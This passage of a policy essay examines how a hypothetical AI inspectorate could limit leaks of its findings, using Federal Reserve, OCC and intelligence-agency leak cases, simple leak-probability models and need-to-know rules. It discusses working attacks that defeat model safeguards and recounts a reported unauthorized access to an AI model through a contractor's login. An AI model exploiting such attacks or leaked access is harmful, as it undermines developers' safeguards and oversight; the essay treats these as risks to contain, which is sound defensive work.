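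He left this out when the Fed's general counsel interviewed him in 2012. He disclosed it in 2015 to officials from four bodies, including the FBI and the US attorney's office in Manhattan (The Fiscal Times). He resigned on April 4, 2017, almost seven months before his planned retirement. His lawyer said the investigation of him was over and he would face no charges, Crutsinger and Rugaber reported for the Associated Press. The Richmond Fed's own directors may have known about the investigation when they reappointed him, according to documents described in The Intercept's *A Federal Reserve Bank Ignored Insider Trading Investigation When Reappointing Its President* (2017).

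The Fed knew about this leak almost immediately because Medley had sent the information to paying customers. It still took more than two years to learn the details of Lacker's call, and the inspector general never identified the original source.

A second leak, in April 2013, was an accident. A Fed employee who dealt with Congress emailed the full minutes a day early to 154 people, including congressional staff, trade groups and banks. The Fed published the minutes early the next morning, which ended the recipients' advantage, and asked market regulators to look for suspicious trades. An agency that accidentally emailed a working attack on an AI model couldn't respond by publishing it, because that would give the attack to everyone.

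### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal worked for seven years as a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Goldman assigned him to advise a midsize bank he had once supervised, even though the Fed had told him not to work with that bank until early 2015. His friend Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

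On September 26, Bansal forwarded one of Gross's emails, which contained confidential supervisory information, to members of his team at Goldman (HousingWire's *Goldman bankers fired after leaking confidential Fed info*). When managers found out where the information came from, the bank fired him and another banker. The leak ended in less than three months, largely because Bansal showed the material to colleagues. If he had kept the documents to himself and used them to give unusually good advice, Goldman might never have noticed.

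Gross admitted sending the information and pleaded guilty to theft of government property, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in prison (Newsday's *Jason Gross gets prison under plea deal for theft of info*). Bansal pleaded guilty to the same offense a day later, in November 2015 (International Business Times). A judge gave Bansal two years' probation and a $5,000 fine. The Federal Reserve barred him from banking for life, and Gross accepted a ban in his plea agreement (BankersOnline's *Banker banned from industry*). The SEC also barred Bansal from working for brokers and investment advisers.

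Goldman paid far more than either man. It settled with New York State for $50 million, admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal, and accepted a three-year ban on access to certain confidential regulatory information. The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016. Fining the recipient makes sense because a company that hires former inspectors is well placed to ask where their information came from. The threat of a penalty that size would give an AI developer good reason to keep a newly hired inspector away from questions about a rival they had recently inspected.

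Rules for people who leave an agency would have helped only a little. The Office of Financial Research, the Treasury's data office, makes staff who have seen confidential business data wait a year before joining a financial company. A similar rule would have delayed Bansal's move to Goldman, but it wouldn't have applied to Gross, who was still at his agency. A former inspector can stay well informed for years if a friend at the agency sends documents.

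### An adviser's classes in China

John Harold Rogers was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve Board's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. Federal agents arrested him in January 2025, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit economic espionage for China and with lying to investigators. According to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*, he met in hotel rooms in China with Chinese intelligence officers who posed as graduate students, and they called the meetings "classes".

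Prosecutors said that Rogers printed restricted documents to take on a trip and emailed others to his personal account after removing their classification markings. They also alleged that he got some material by asking for it. *Former Federal Reserve Adviser Arrested for Allegedly Passing US Trade Secrets* (Fu, 2025) reports that the indictment describes a Fed governor's briefing book marked "do not disseminate". Rogers allegedly told a colleague that he wanted it for his own use, as an example of how information flows, and then forwarded it to his personal account against the colleague's request.

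In February 2026, a jury acquitted him of the conspiracy charge but convicted him of making a false statement (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026)). When the inspector general's investigators asked him in February 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board, he answered, "Never." The conviction suggests that the jury thought he had shared restricted information, but not that it believed he had plotted to steal secrets for China. The Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* quotes the US attorney saying that he spent years passing sensitive information to Chinese spies, which goes further than the verdict.

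Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced Rogers to 38 months in prison in July 2026, though prosecutors had asked for 60. The South China Morning Post's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026) reports that the nearly 18 months he had already spent in custody will count toward the sentence.

Prosecutors say Rogers's secret relationship with a Chinese operative began in 2017. Investigators questioned him about three years later and arrested him almost five years after that. Prosecutors have not explained in their announcements what first made anyone suspicious. Rogers stayed at the Fed until 2021. Fu reports that, according to investigators, he emailed former colleagues there in August 2023, about two years after he left, to ask for two internal spreadsheets.

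The approach that prosecutors described would suit an intelligence service interested in AI. It began with academic contacts and offers of travel, which experts at an AI testing agency also receive for innocent reasons. Banning these experts from foreign conferences would drive away good staff. Requiring them to report repeated contacts and paid trips would do much less harm, though someone willing to lie to an investigator would probably also lie in these reports.

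### The examiner who traded on bank earnings

Robert Brian Thompson, a senior examiner at the Richmond Fed, lied on this kind of form. He managed a team that examined large banks. His job gave him access to stress-test results and earnings that the banks had not yet announced, according to Banking Dive. Between October 2020 and February 2024, he made 69 trades in the shares and options of seven financial institutions and earned about $772,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former senior manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond pleads guilty*.

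For example, in October 2023, a Fed colleague emailed him that Capital One's results would beat forecasts. He bought $678,000 worth of its shares hours before the announcement and made about $79,000. In January 2024, he learned that New York Community Bancorp would announce unexpected losses, so he spent $14,000 on options that would pay off if its share price fell. He made roughly $505,000 within a week (Richmond BizSense's *Former Richmond Fed bank examiner pleads guilty to insider trading* (2024)).

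The Fed bans employees in Thompson's position from trading bank securities. Every year from 2020 to 2024, he declared that he owned none, while he held more than $500,000 worth of them. Either nobody at the Richmond Fed checked his declarations against his brokerage accounts during those years, or the checks did not stop him.

The SEC's market abuse unit found him from outside the Fed by analyzing his trades with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American stocks and options (SEC (2024)). He had been trading on confidential information for more than three years. A judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison in March 2025, as WTVR's *'How big is your house?' Judge asks while sentencing ex-Fed worker* (2025) reported. The civil case ended that July with an order to give up $584,873 plus interest, which the forfeiture in his criminal case had already covered (SEC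 (2025)).

An AI inspector who sold shares in a listed developer just before news of a serious incident could be caught in much the same way. But the method relies on market databases, so it works only if the leaker trades. It would not catch an inspector who described a training method to a competitor.

### The Comptroller's email

The largest of these leaks by volume of material came from an intrusion into email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 banks, and did not require a disloyal employee. On February 11, 2025, the OCC learned that an administrative account was interacting with its employees' mailboxes in an unusual way, and it confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorized, according to its April notice (OCC (2025)). In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) explained that the intruder had used a service account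 with administrator-level privileges. Service accounts belong to software rather than to a person, so unusual activity on one may go unnoticed.

Microsoft alerted the OCC to the suspicious activity, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, which says the breach began in May 2023. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives the start as June 2023 and reports that the hackers probably got into more than 150,000 emails from over 100 accounts. Whichever start date is right, the hackers could read examiners' email for about 20 months.

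The emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. They may also have included assessments of the banks' computer defenses and the contents of National Security Letters, which the FBI uses to demand records in terrorism and espionage investigations (PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*). An intruder could therefore have learned about weaknesses in a bank's network from its supervisor's emails. Two months after the discovery, the OCC was still working out what data the intruder had reached.

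In April, JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P lists Bank of America among the banks that paused some transfers. A former OCC enforcement official said the restrictions fundamentally challenge the agency's authority to examine banks, according to GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*.

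That seems too strong for banks that already have examiners on the premises, who can read a file without anyone emailing it. The problem would be much more serious for an inspectorate that works remotely. An AI developer whose testing is voluntary could also go further than the banks did and stop supplying the information altogether. In the spring of 2025, the hackers had already read the mail, and the clearest harm fell on the OCC, which lost some of the data it had been receiving and had to answer to committees in both chambers of Congress.

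The OCC's experience is a warning for an agency that plans to share AI findings widely. A secure system for inspection files gives little protection if officials discuss the contents by email. A message to a dozen colleagues puts a copy in each of their mailboxes, and an attacker with administrator privileges can read them all without knowing which officials to target.

### Contractors and a tester's login

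Outside firms both used information from the banking leaks and helped detect and investigate them. Medley sold confidential information, and Goldman used confidential information to advise a client. Microsoft noticed the intruder at the OCC, and independent reviewers then helped read the compromised emails to establish what had been exposed. That review was necessary, but it meant that still more people read the banks' secrets.

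In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that knowledge from an earlier data breach also helped them.

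The group kept using the model until Bloomberg revealed its access on April 21. Fortune (2026) reports that the access began earlier that month, so it lasted less than three weeks. A person familiar with the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the members had not used the model for cybersecurity. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but outsiders could not easily confirm how the group had used the model.

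Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The first reports mention no penalty for anyone.

The forum's members could use Mythos but did not have its weights or an inspector's findings, so a rival could not have copied the model from what they had. But the case resembles Gross's in that someone with legitimate access gave friends access too, and the organization that owned the secret apparently learned of it from others.

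A government inspectorate would probably hire contractors too, since few civil servants can test a frontier model. The contracting firm would choose the staff and often the computers, so the inspectorate would know less about who was using each login. It could require a separate account for each person that works with only one model and one set of devices and expires when the assignment ends. It should also apply its rules on trading and outside contacts to contractors. The Fed's ban on owning bank stocks applies to its employees, and a contractor may sign only a nondisclosure agreement.

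### Which leaks tighter access would have prevented

Tighter access would have helped most at the OCC and Anthropic. Few programs need to read a hundred mailboxes, and the OCC breach would have exposed far less if the service account had been limited to what its software required. At Anthropic, the contractor's employee presumably needed access to some models, but did not need to give a forum access to Mythos. A login that worked only on the contractor's own devices would probably have kept the others out, unless they found another weakness.

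Rogers is a less certain case. If the indictment was right about the briefing book, a colleague who insisted on a work reason for sharing it would have kept it from him. But as a senior adviser, he could see much confidential material without asking. Software that stops marked documents from being emailed out would have missed the ones whose markings he had removed, and it could not have stopped him from carrying out printed pages.

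A need-to-know rule would have prevented Gross's leak if his job did not require files on the bank that Bansal was advising. If he did need them, the Fed could not have withheld them without taking him off the work, but it could have noticed that he was repeatedly sending bank documents to Goldman.

Limiting access would have done almost nothing to stop Thompson, who needed banks' results to supervise them. Checking his declarations against his broker's records would have exposed him after the first year. A shorter access list would still have included Lacker, because presidents of the regional banks take part in setting interest rates, but it would have helped the investigators, who had about 60 people to consider and no record of what each had said on the telephone. A rule that a second official must join any call with an analyst might have made Lacker more careful.

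None of these discoveries is known to have started with a log showing that somebody had opened the wrong file. Medley published its information, Bansal forwarded an email, Thompson traded, Microsoft raised an alarm and a person who knew about the forum talked to a reporter. The public record doesn't explain how Rogers came under suspicion. An inspectorate should still keep access logs, because they can narrow the list of suspects once it knows there has been a leak. But it may never find people who quietly pass a secret to contacts who are just as discreet in using it. If an AI developer's training method leaked that way, the developer might notice only that a rival's next model had improved.

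## The channels compared: how each added recipient raises the chance of a leak

A finding can leak from the agency that gathered it before anyone shares it, as happened at the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office. Each channel for sharing adds to that risk because more people and computers then hold the finding. The numbers of recipients below are rough estimates where no earlier case provides one.

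| Channel | Typical recipients | Legal bar on disclosure | Penalty for a leak | What happened in earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originating agency, before any sharing | The inspectors and their managers | Trade Secrets Act, agency rules | Dismissal, industry ban, prison | An examiner sent files to a friend at Goldman Sachs; hackers read the Comptroller's email for about 20 months |
| Other US agencies | Dozens of officials | The same, plus the terms of the transfer | The same | The tax agency gave immigration officers about 47,000 addresses before a judge halted the sharing |
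| Intelligence agencies | Cleared staff, number unpublished | Classification rules | Prison | The United States kept intercepts from UN inspections in Iraq for its own use |
| Congressional committee | A few dozen members and staff | Rules of the House or Senate | For members' words in a hearing, only what their own chamber imposes | A Senate panel published bank examiners' emails |
| Gang of Eight | Eight members | Classification rules, terms of the briefing | As for a committee | Nobody traced a leak to the eight, who complained of hearing too little |
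| Courts | Lawyers and a few experts, or everyone if the judge unseals | Protective order or seal | Contempt of court | The HSBC monitor's report stayed sealed |
| Public requests | Anyone | FOIA exemptions, Trade Secrets Act | Prosecution of an official who releases secrets unlawfully | Agencies withheld the HSBC report and the AI testing framework |
| Allied governments | From two authorities to more than 20 | Each country's secrecy laws, a non-binding memorandum | Local penalties, loss of future cooperation | No known leak in the bank colleges; some members heard bad news late |

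The number of recipients alone is a poor guide to the chance of a leak. Material released through public requests has the most potential readers, but very little was released this way in these cases because an agency checks every page first. A Senate committee has far fewer readers, yet one of its panels deliberately published the examiners' emails. The originating agencies appear to have the worst record, partly because their leaks led to trials and investigations that anyone can read about.

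### A simple model

Suppose that each of *n* people who know a finding leaks it in a given year with probability *q*, and that intruders breach each of *k* computer systems holding it with probability *s*. One person keeps quiet with probability 1 − *q*. If people act independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The same reasoning applies to the systems, so the chance of at least one leak in the year is:

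1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* (1 − *s*)^*k*

Take *q* = 0.1 percent and *s* = 1 percent. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| People | Systems | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 200 | 1 | 19% |
| 200 | 5 | 22% |

Most of the increase comes from the 180 extra people. But one more system adds about as much risk as ten more people, so an agency that emails a finding to five officials elsewhere may add more risk through their mail server than through the officials.

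Suppose all 200 people receive a one-page summary, while only the first 20 people and one system hold the working attack on a model's safeguards. The summary still has a 22 percent chance of leaking, but the chance that the attack leaks stays near 3 percent, as long as nobody can work it out from the summary.

The chance of a leak also grows with time. At the same rates, it would reach 14 percent over five years for the smaller group and 71 percent for the larger one. Over a single month, the larger group's risk is only about 2 percent. A weakness that the developer fixes within a month is therefore less likely to leak before it is fixed, even if 200 people know about it, than one that 20 people have to keep secret for a year.

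### Where the assumptions fail

Some people have stronger reasons to leak than others. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by betraying it, according to the article *Suspicious conspiracy theories*. An inspector who knows a training method worth a fortune to a rival is more tempted than one who knows only that a safeguard failed. Suppose that one of the 200 people has a 10 percent chance of leaking and the other 199 have a 0.05 percent chance each. The total risk is about 18 percent, almost the same as if everyone had the 0.1 percent rate. But removing that one person would cut it to under 10 percent, while removing anyone else would barely change it.

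Leaks are also not independent of one another. Gross kept sending documents to Goldman Sachs because he had a friend there. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a government contractor accused of leaking defense information to someone who repeatedly posted classified material to an online publication, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). If the accusation is true, that one relationship could account for several disclosures.

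Clustering of this kind can make the formula overstate the chance of a leak while understating how bad one would be. If five systems run the same flawed software and an intruder who can open one can open them all, the yearly chance of a breach is 1 percent instead of nearly 5 percent, but a breach exposes all five. A shared grievance instead raises everyone's chance of leaking at the same time. Inspectors who all believe their agency is hiding a dangerous model might be much more likely to talk than the same people in an ordinary year.

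The formula also treats the theft of one file the same as the theft of a whole archive. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) reported that stolen data had exposed analysts working on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. An AI inspectorate that kept its findings on every developer in one database could lose them all in a single theft.

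A leak rate based on known leaks is too low if some leaks stay hidden. Nobody knows what fraction of leaks investigators find, but if they find one in ten, the true rate is ten times the observed one.

### An estimate from exposed conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate *q* is in Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which estimates how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. Grimes used three real scandals. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had by then reached at least one half, and calculated the leak rate per person that this implied.

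| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee experiment, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, compared with about 42 people at the highest rate.

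The headcounts are the weakest part of Grimes's estimate. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to get the lowest plausible rate, which assumes that conspirators keep secrets well. That suits an argument against conspiracy theories, but an agency planning its security would want to err toward a higher rate.

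Another flaw pushes the rate up. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his large headcounts more than offset it. Grimes may be right, but three cases can't establish that, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Hagen adds that the three scandals have little in common. Doctors had published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, so that experiment was hardly a secret in the usual sense. He also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators. Hagen accepts only part of this, since all three worked for the institutions involved. The distinction matters little for an inspection agency, because an employee who discovers a secret can leak it as easily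 as one who was told it.

The formula also fails when the group shrinks over time, as a reader comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out. It made the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a leaked secret stays leaked. Grimes accepted the point, and the critics agreed that the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used a corrected formula but took its leak rate from the lowest of the earlier estimates, so the shortage of data remained. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) had already criticized that shortage, noting that Grimes had no small conspiracies of 10 or 20 people, which is about the size of the group that would hold a working attack.

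### What governments have counted

US intelligence agencies refer suspected criminal leaks of classified information to the Justice Department. They made an average of 39 referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Intercept (2021) gives 71 for 2019, and a Justice Department letter gives 55 for 2020.

The 2017 jump in referrals may exaggerate the increase in leaking. Many of the referrals concerned leaks from months or years earlier, under President Obama, according to the Project On Government Oversight. A new administration that looks for old leaks will find more of them. The totals also leave out accidental and insignificant disclosures.

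Few leak referrals lead to a culprit. Agencies made 183 of these referrals, known as "crimes reports," from 2005 to 2009, and in those years the FBI opened 26 leak investigations and identified 14 suspects, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Daily Beast reported 334 referrals during Trump's first term, which had led to eight prosecutions by the end of the term. The Justice Department told Congress that the usual obstacle was the agency's inability to identify everyone who had authorized access. An agency that can't identify those people can't calculate a leak rate either, because it doesn't know *n*, the number of people with access.

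Congress may not hear about leaks that officials find. The director of national intelligence must tell the intelligence committees about a significant leak of classified information within seven days. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, publicly announced that she had referred a leak to the Justice Department, but The Intercept (2025) reported that she appeared never to have told the committees about it.

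The tax agency's figures are more useful, because they come with an approximate number of employees. GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022) counted cases that the Internal Revenue Service closed between fiscal 2012 and 2021. The agency confirmed 462 cases in which employees deliberately looked at tax records without authority, and 49 in which they deliberately disclosed tax information. One division's roughly 37,000 employees made up about 42 percent of the workforce, which implies a total of about 88,000. That works out to about one confirmed snooping case a year for every 1,900 employees, and one confirmed disclosure case a year for every 18,000.

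The true rates are probably higher. The agency closed another 380 snooping cases without a finding because the employee had left. GAO could count a disclosure only if the same case also involved snooping, and it left out contractors. Many employees also had no regular access to tax records, so the rate among those who did must be higher than the average. But the agency logs access to its tax systems and its investigators search the logs for snooping, so it may catch more of its offenders than most agencies do.

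Applied to 200 people, with computer breaches left out, the rates give very different answers:

| Source of the rate | Leak rate per person per year | Chance that at least one of 200 people leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| Confirmed tax disclosures, from GAO | 0.006% | 1.1% |
| Grimes, highest | 0.025% | 4.8% |
| Assumption in the worked example | 0.1% | 18% |

The assumed rate is higher than all three estimates. It could still be too low for a secret that a foreign government is trying to buy, since spies have little reason to recruit a tax clerk for access to people's incomes.

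### How bad the leak would be

The number of leaks doesn't measure the damage they do, because one person with access to an archive can do more harm than dozens of people who each reveal a sentence. The Federation of American Scientists lists 33 leak referrals for 2010, when Chelsea Manning released a huge number of government documents, and 44 for 2009, when there was no leak of that size.

A better measure is expected harm, the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that a leaked summary does 1 unit of damage and a leaked attack does 100. If all 200 people and five systems hold both the summary and the attack, the expected harm is about 22 units a year. If only 20 people and one system hold the attack, it falls to about 3.2, even though the same number of people know that the safeguard failed.

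The damage also depends on whether the developer finds out. A newspaper story about a defeated safeguard embarrasses the developer, but the developer learns from it that a fix is urgent. If an inspector quietly sells the same attack to a criminal group, the developer doesn't know there is anything to fix.

### Why the model can't rank the channels

To rank the channels, an agency would need a separate *q* and *s* for each, and nobody has measured them. If each official had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year and each member of Congress had a 2.5 percent chance, briefing the Gang of Eight would be about as risky as telling 200 officials. Either would carry roughly an 18 percent chance of a leak that year. If members were as discreet as officials, the risk from briefing the eight would be under 1 percent. No leak has been traced to the eight, but that doesn't establish that they are discreet,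 because investigators rarely trace leaks to anyone.

Computer systems are no easier to compare. The GAO has reported that the tax agency has no direct authority to inspect a recipient's safeguards when it shares data under certain laws. An agency that shares inspection findings without that authority has to guess *s* for the recipient's systems.

The formula also leaves out lawful disclosure and new uses of the data. The senators who published JPMorgan's emails were not leaking, and neither were the tax officials who sent addresses to immigration officers under a signed agreement. For several channels, such disclosures and uses may be bigger risks to a developer than a careless or dishonest recipient.

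An AI inspectorate could start to fill the gap by publishing each year how many people and systems held its findings, how many violations it confirmed and how it discovered them. It should report contractors and outside recipients separately, since the tax figures cover neither. With only a few hundred people involved, several years might pass without a confirmed leak, so the inspectorate would have to pool its figures with those of similar agencies to estimate a rate.

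## Need-to-know limits: what they contain and what they cost

Even without a reliable estimate of how often leaks occur, an AI inspectorate can limit what any one leak reveals. US intelligence agencies have divided information into compartments for this purpose for decades, and the inspectorate could copy many of their rules. It should also study how those rules fail, because compartments have kept warnings from people who needed them and have sometimes failed to protect secrets.

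### The tools and what each one stops

The most useful step is to separate a conclusion from its evidence. Intelligence agencies do this with a tearline, a passage that gives the substance of a report without its sources and methods. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the passage to be consistent with the full report. Someone who leaks a tearline about a defeated safeguard can't reveal how it was defeated. But readers can't check the conclusion without the evidence, so they have to trust the agency.

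An agency can also write several versions of a finding, with more detail for fewer readers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers tell only governments how they build their models, but share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts too. They conceded that the two categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model can also be part of what makes it capable. The wider group would apparently also get the results of adversarial tests. That is too many readers for an attack that still works, so an inspectorate should restrict such attacks to a separate, much smaller group.

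A named access list keeps out everyone who isn't on it, including people with high clearances. Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009 to govern classified information, allows special access programs that restrict access in this way. Normally only a few cabinet-level officials or their deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules are inadequate. They must also keep the number of readers reasonably small and review the program every year.

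Originator control limits what those readers can do next. Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives classified information may pass it to another US agency unless the originating agency has marked it as needing consent. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* requires recipients of intelligence marked this way to get permission before passing it on or taking any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. An AI inspectorate should copy the rule on taking action, because it would forbid a spy agency to exploit a defeated safeguard without the inspectorate's agreement.

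The control has gaps. A recipient may share marked intelligence within its own organization, and each intelligence agency counts as one organization, so a report sent to one NSA office can reach any other NSA office that needs it. The marking also applies only to classified intelligence, so an AI inspectorate would have to write its own rule for unclassified findings.

A reading room where nobody can make copies keeps a document out of officials' email, where a hacker could find it, and out of their agency's files, where a FOIA requester could ask for it. Congressional committees sometimes accept this arrangement. Readers can still remember what they saw, and a short attack is easier to memorize than a training method. Brundage and colleagues also point to the protection offered by "clean teams", which are used in corporate mergers. Members of these teams read confidential material but stay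 out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. For example, an official who had read one developer's training methods would not help choose between that developer and a rival for a government contract.

Access logs record who opened a file and when. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), two Defense Department officials told senators that simply knowing about such monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief". That effect probably depends on people believing that someone reads the logs. The Markle Foundation, whose task force studied information sharing, recommends logs that nobody can alter, so that administrators can't erase records of their own access.

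An agency can help trace leaks by giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording or spacing, so that a photograph of a leaked page shows which copy it came from. A leaker can defeat this by paraphrasing the contents. If the document contains the requests used in an AI attack, the agency would have to vary only the surrounding text, because changing a few words of the requests might stop the attack from working.

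Finally, the originating agency can keep the file on its own system and answer questions about it. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) describes a State Department plan for a database that would show cleared officials a cable's subject line but not its text. Anyone who needed the full cable would request it through their own agency. Similarly, a bank regulator could ask an AI inspectorate whether a weakness affects a particular model and get a yes or no. This stops a thief at the regulator from taking the file, though someone who asks enough questions may reconstruct part of it.

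### One defeated safeguard, six recipients

Consider again the inspector's file on the defeated cyberattack safeguard, which includes the engineer's admission. An inspectorate could divide it like this:

| Recipient | What it gets | What it doesn't get | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another regulator | A warning that describes what the model will help with and when the company expects a fix | Requests, transcripts, names | The inspectorate's duty officer |
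| Intelligence agency | The warning and the technical explanation; a few named analysts read the requests in a reading room | Interview notes | The head of the inspectorate, with a written ban on operational use |
| Congressional committee | The conclusion, the admission, a full timeline and a list of everyone told; cleared staff can view the attack | Its own copy of the attack | The head of the inspectorate, after notifying the company |
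| Court | The admission and the relevant dates, under a protective order | The attack, unless the case depends on it | The judge |
| Partner institute | The requests and the technical explanation, for a named list of testers | Interview notes, training methods | The head of the inspectorate, under a memorandum |
| Public | The conclusion and the dates, once a fix has passed a retest | The attack, employees' names | The head of the inspectorate; an inspector general checks the summary |

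The partner institute gets more technical detail than the committee can take away, because its testers need to run the attack against the repaired model. The committee gets more about people and dates, because it has to judge whether the company and the inspectors behaved properly. The committee can also subpoena the rest, so the limit on copies depends partly on its choosing not to.

The intelligence agency is the hardest case, because it might use the requests in its own operations. A written ban would at least make such use a violation that somebody could investigate. The ban wouldn't help if the NSA had found the weakness in its own classified tests, because it would then be the originating agency and set the conditions for everyone else.

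Publication shouldn't wait forever for a fix. If the company still hasn't repaired the safeguard when it wants to sell the model, customers need at least the inspection's conclusion.

### Deadlines and appeals

ODNI's rules require the originating intelligence agency to review a sharing request within three days and generally to decide within seven. The agency has 24 hours if somebody must act immediately, for instance to make an arrest. When an imminent threat to life or to the country requires an answer in under eight hours, the emergency clause of the 2009 order lets an agency head disclose classified information even to people without clearances. The agency head must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly to the originator.

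The tearline directive goes further for some domestic threats. If a report identifies a specific target or method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified version even before it has evaluated the threat, and state how credible the source is. An AI inspectorate could adopt this rule for models already on sale. Regulators would get a warning within 24 hours of the first successful attack, labeled as unconfirmed if nobody had reproduced the attack. For an unreleased model, a warning within a week is usually soon enough, unless early customers already have the model or someone may have stolen the weights.

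An agency that refuses to share should have to justify the refusal to someone else. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) makes refusal fairly difficult. The agency holding the information must accept the requester's account of why it is needed, unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. To refuse because sharing is risky, it must give concrete facts showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need. If the requester's agency disputes the refusal, review boards at both agencies, whose members normally have clearance for everything, try to settle it. If they fail, the director of national intelligence decides.

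This procedure is much too slow for a working attack. If each stage takes its full time, the dispute reaches the director after 40 business days, and the director has no deadline. Expedited review only requires everyone to make every effort to hurry. Only intelligence agencies can use the procedure, so it wouldn't be available to a bank or hospital regulator.

An AI inspectorate could borrow the idea of fully cleared reviewers and give a panel of them one day to decide urgent appeals from other agencies. Committees, litigants and FOIA requesters already have legal remedies, but a foreign partner doesn't, so its memorandum with the inspectorate should name a senior official who will reconsider a refusal to share findings. The developer should also be able to object to a release, but not to delay an urgent warning.

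### Warnings kept apart before September 11

The 9/11 Commission called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to connecting scattered clues. The NSA had information that would have helped identify the hijacker Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but nobody asked. In other cases, an agency distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or rules prevented it from sharing information that someone had requested.

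The commission mainly criticized need to know for assuming that an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commission was looking back at a catastrophe, when the important clues are easy to pick out, and it couldn't count the leaks that wider sharing might have caused. But its main criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because an analyst can't request a report she doesn't know exists, and the report's author may not know that she has the information that would complete it.

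AI inspectors could easily repeat this mistake by creating one compartment for each company. Suppose an inspector at one developer finds that a strange sequence of characters defeats a safeguard, and an inspector at another developer later finds nearly the same thing. Each finding alone looks like a defect in one product, but together they suggest a flaw that many models share, or a criminal group trying the same method everywhere. If neither inspector may read the other's file, nobody will connect the two findings.

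The commission proposed that agencies separate information from its sources when they first write a report, and begin with the most shareable version. Officials across the government could search those versions and ask for more, and the network would log their queries. An inspectorate could keep a similar index, with a short description of each weakness but no company names or working attacks. A few technical staff would still need to read every company's file to catch similarities that don't show up in the descriptions. Those staff would be the most valuable targets for a spy, so the inspectorate should monitor them most closely.

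### Manning and Teixeira

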